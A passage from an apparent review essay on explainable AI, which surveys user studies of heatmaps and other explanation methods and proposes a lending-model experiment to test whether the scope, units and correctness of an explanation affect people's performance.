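| Moderating posts | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Lending audit | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Gene study | 0 | 3 | 15 |

Factorisation gives every task *i* two numbers, *u*, and every method *j* two numbers, *v*, chosen so that

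$$M_{ij} \approx u_{i1}v_{1j} + u_{i2}v_{2j}$$

Here the methods get (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 5), from left to right. The lending audit gets (1, 2), so its entry for global curves is 1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10. The bedside alert gets (2, 0), moderation gets (3, 0) and the gene study gets (0, 3). With these values, the formula reproduces all twelve entries.

The categories are useful for a new task because results from methods already tested can predict how an untested one will perform. Suppose an insurer tests two methods for reviewing claims and finds that local reasons add 4 points and similar cases add 3. Only the pair (1, 1) fits both results, and it predicts that global curves would add 5. The insurer should therefore try global curves next, although nobody has yet used them for claims.

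The calculation doesn't label the dimensions it finds. The first might be the need to judge a single case or time pressure, because bedside alerts and moderation involve both. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to guess what a dimension meant and then check the guess with more experiments. Their two lists are guesses about the dimensions, made before doing the calculation. The lists can help a designer choose a method only if the best method changes from task to task and the listed dimensions predict how.

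Few experiments exist to fill such a matrix. Even if Suh and colleagues had missed nine out of ten tests with people, only 7% of papers on explainable AI would include one. Many of the tests they found would help little here, because participants only said whether a method seemed explainable or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### Six heatmap methods on three tasks

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) filled in a small matrix of this kind. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers, of whom about 240 per task passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. A baseline group saw the predictions but no heatmaps.

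In one task, the model told wolves from huskies by the background. In another, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't distinguish by shape. In the third, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it did so. Each method's score is participants' accuracy with its heatmaps divided by the baseline group's accuracy. With Grad-CAM, for example, participants predicted the wolf model's output correctly 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% at baseline, for a score of 1.34.

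| Heatmap method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one region at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

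Three methods significantly beat the baseline on wolves and three on leaves, but only SmoothGrad did so on both. No method helped with foxes. The task mattered more than the method. The average score over the six real methods ranged from 0.95 for foxes to 1.17 for wolves, while the methods' averages over the three tasks ranged only from 1.02 to 1.11.

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on foxes because, as with the zebra, they show only which parts of the image influenced the model. Highlighting an ear is little help when both species' ears look much the same. Their finding that heatmaps were less useful the more alike the two classes' highlighted regions were supports this explanation. But with only three tasks, something else about the foxes could have produced the same pattern.

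The 2017 lists would not have predicted this result. All three tasks had lay users and the same time limits, and all six methods gave local explanations that highlighted parts of an image. The tasks differed in what the user needed to discover, which comes under the area of incompleteness, but neither list includes how similar the classes look.

Testing one method on one task in the experiment cost about $50, so a matrix of 20 tasks and 20 methods would cost about $20,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted real tasks with domain experts, which would cost far more.

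Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found a similar pattern in a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps. The choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect, and the user's task had more. Heatmaps helped more often when people judged the AI, for example by predicting its output, than when they classified the image themselves. The benefits usually appeared only where the AI's prediction was wrong if people were judging it, and only where it was right if they were classifying images.

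That last difference matters for safety because a heatmap that helps a developer find a model's errors may not help a radiologist who has received a wrong prediction. The review covers only heatmaps, so it can't show whether switching to concepts or examples would matter as little as switching between heatmaps.

### Faults that users don't suspect

In LIME's wolf test, many participants suspected the snow before they saw an explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations expose faults that users have no reason to suspect. The researchers trained models on altered images. For example, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more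 than 85% of the time.

Heatmaps of tagged X-rays highlighted the tag, but they also tended to do so for models that ignored it. On X-rays without the tag, neither heatmaps nor TCAV scores for ordinary medical concepts reliably distinguished faulty models from sound ones. A developer who inspected only untagged X-rays would probably have missed the fault.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had been warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Without explanations, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 4 whether or not people had been warned. Among people who had not been warned, the median fell to 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of the most influential training images, which suggests doubt but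 not rejection. The influential images also lowered the rating of a sound classifier to 3. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2.

This supports one of the 2017 dimensions, the severity of incompleteness. An engineer with a list of suspected faults can test each one as a concept, but none of the three kinds of explanation provided general assurance that nothing is wrong.

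*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this problem. The score can show that an explanation contains a clue, but finding out whether people would notice it requires testing them.

### Changing the format and changing the content

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) found no sign that an explanation's format matters, though we might expect it to if fit to the task matters. They studied Bayesian optimisation, in which software looks for a machine's best settings by trying some and using the results to choose what to try next. The 213 participants used a simulated egg cooker with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. The software recommended slightly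 wrong values, and participants had five attempts to adjust them and produce a soft-boiled egg.

Each participant cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation. One group saw a bar chart, one a list of rules and one a written text. With an explanation, the share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%, and the mental demand participants reported fell from 65 to 59 out of 100. The three formats did not differ significantly in success (p = 0.47), in the number of attempts or in overall task load (p = 0.89).

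Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the round with explanations always came second. The comparison between formats doesn't have this problem, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because all three formats gave largely the same information about which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the formats presented the same chunks in different ways. The study therefore suggests that a designer can let users choose between a chart and a sentence, but it provides little evidence about the choice between features and past cases.

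Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, varied the content of the explanations. Their 288 participants, most of whom knew little about lending, each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four other groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar past applications, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

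Cau and Spano predicted that feature attributions would produce the most accurate decisions, but they found no significant difference between the groups at their threshold of p < 0.01. People rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions. Yet in a later, exploratory analysis, counterfactuals improved accuracy, though the benefit was smaller when the AI's prediction was correct. They also reduced mental effort when the AI was right.

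The exploratory result needs replication, since examining many combinations will turn up some that look significant by chance. If it holds, the explanation people found hardest to follow also helped them most. The study measured how easy people found the explanations, not how well they understood them, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals reduce understanding.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

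Two explanations of the same form can differ in how accurately they describe the model. In their March 2026 time-series experiment, Baer and colleagues varied only how much the heatmap overlapped the part of the line that mattered. Participants' accuracy was 69.0% with full overlap and fell to 54.4%, close to guessing, with 70% overlap.

Reducing the overlap further, to 55%, made no meaningful difference. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% overlap than at 100%, but this comparison was inconclusive because the margin of error ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues suggest that a heatmap is almost useless for this task below some threshold between 70% and 100% overlap.

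Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the answers right. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. Only 12 of those 23 people could correctly state the rule.

A matrix with a single column for "heatmaps" would not show any of this. Suppose that people who see rules instead of heatmaps are right 60% of the time. Their accuracy would be 9 points lower than with a fully correct heatmap and almost 6 points higher than with one that has 70% overlap. A designer who chooses by form alone could therefore pick the worse explanation, and would need to check correctness before comparing forms.

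Colin and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because a standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps were useful. But the explanation methods they compared also differed in appearance and complexity, and may have differed too little in faithfulness for an effect to show. Baer and colleagues avoided that problem by moving the highlighted area sideways, but this is only one way an explanation can be wrong.

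### Why the results conflict

Studies often measure different outcomes. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Rong and colleagues' survey of user studies found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance. People's preference for an explanation is a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 40% of people shown heatmaps with 70% overlap said they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they did little better than guessing. Participants' ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

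Preferences also depend on who is answering. In Stefanowski's survey using animal photos, people with experience of explanation methods more strongly preferred ProtoPNet, while those without it preferred ACE. A developer who tests a display on colleagues might therefore choose one that customers like less.

Studies often test explanations on crowd workers and students instead of experts. Suh and colleagues found many papers that recruited students to test tools meant for professionals such as doctors and pilots, and some others that had only two or three experts. Thirteen of the 128 papers with human tests did not report the number of participants. Experts can use explanations that would mean little to a layperson. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes two randomised experiments, one with factory workers looking for defective products and one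 with radiologists looking for lung lesions. Everyone received the same AI score, and those who also saw a heatmap did better. These participants could check a highlighted area against what they knew, whereas Colin and colleagues' participants had to learn about foxes from the heatmaps.

The comparison group can also determine the result. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people decided better with AI predictions than without them, but the evidence that explanations added any benefit was inconclusive. If the researchers had compared explained predictions only with unaided decisions, they would have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions. Müller cites a review by Schemmer and colleagues that found the same pattern across studies.

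Finally, most studies change several things at once. Comparing a heatmap on a photo with a counterfactual for a loan varies the data, the units and the task together, so no analysis can separate their effects. Ziadeh and Knoche add that papers often describe their tasks too poorly to show how two studies differ. Lage and colleagues' alien experiments avoided much of this problem by changing one property of a rule set at a time, but they covered only rules.

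### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would use one lending model whose formula the researchers know and the participants don't, so that there is a right answer to every question about it. It would vary three properties of the explanations independently:

- Scope: one applicant or the whole model.
- Units: features or past applicants.
- Correctness: fully correct, or with 30% of the statements or past applicants replaced by misleading ones.

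These make eight explanations. A ninth group would see only the model's predictions. Each participant would either tell refused applicants which change would get them a loan or decide whether the model treats homeowners differently from non-owners with the same debt. Both tasks have correct answers, so the researchers could measure performance, and they would ask for preferences separately.

The experiment would need 900 participants, with 50 in each of the 18 groups. Within each task, 200 people would see a local explanation and 200 a global one. If scores vary as much as Baer and colleagues assumed when they planned their study, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference between the tasks in the advantage of local over global explanations.

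If scope matters in the way Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, local explanations should do better on the first task and global ones on the second. If the same explanations do best on both, designers could pay less attention to scope. If explanations based on features work better than those based on past applicants only when both are fully correct, a recommendation to use features would have to specify a minimum standard of correctness. That comparison would be the hardest to make fair, because a misleading past applicant may do more harm than a misleading feature score.

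The researchers could then repeat a few of the conditions with loan officers. Four groups of 50 would be enough to begin testing whether experts rank local and global explanations as laypeople do, but not to detect small differences. The model's predictions should be wrong in some of the cases. Baer and colleagues recommend varying the AI's correctness separately from the explanation's, because an accurate explanation of a bad model should make people trust the model less.

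Even a clear result would apply only to the two tasks tested. To find out whether the categories predict which explanations work, the researchers should choose a third task, such as deciding which of two lending models to adopt, and publish their expected ranking of the eight explanations before running the experiment. If that ranking were no more accurate than chance, the categories would still be useful for describing explanations, but designers could not rely on them to choose an explanation.
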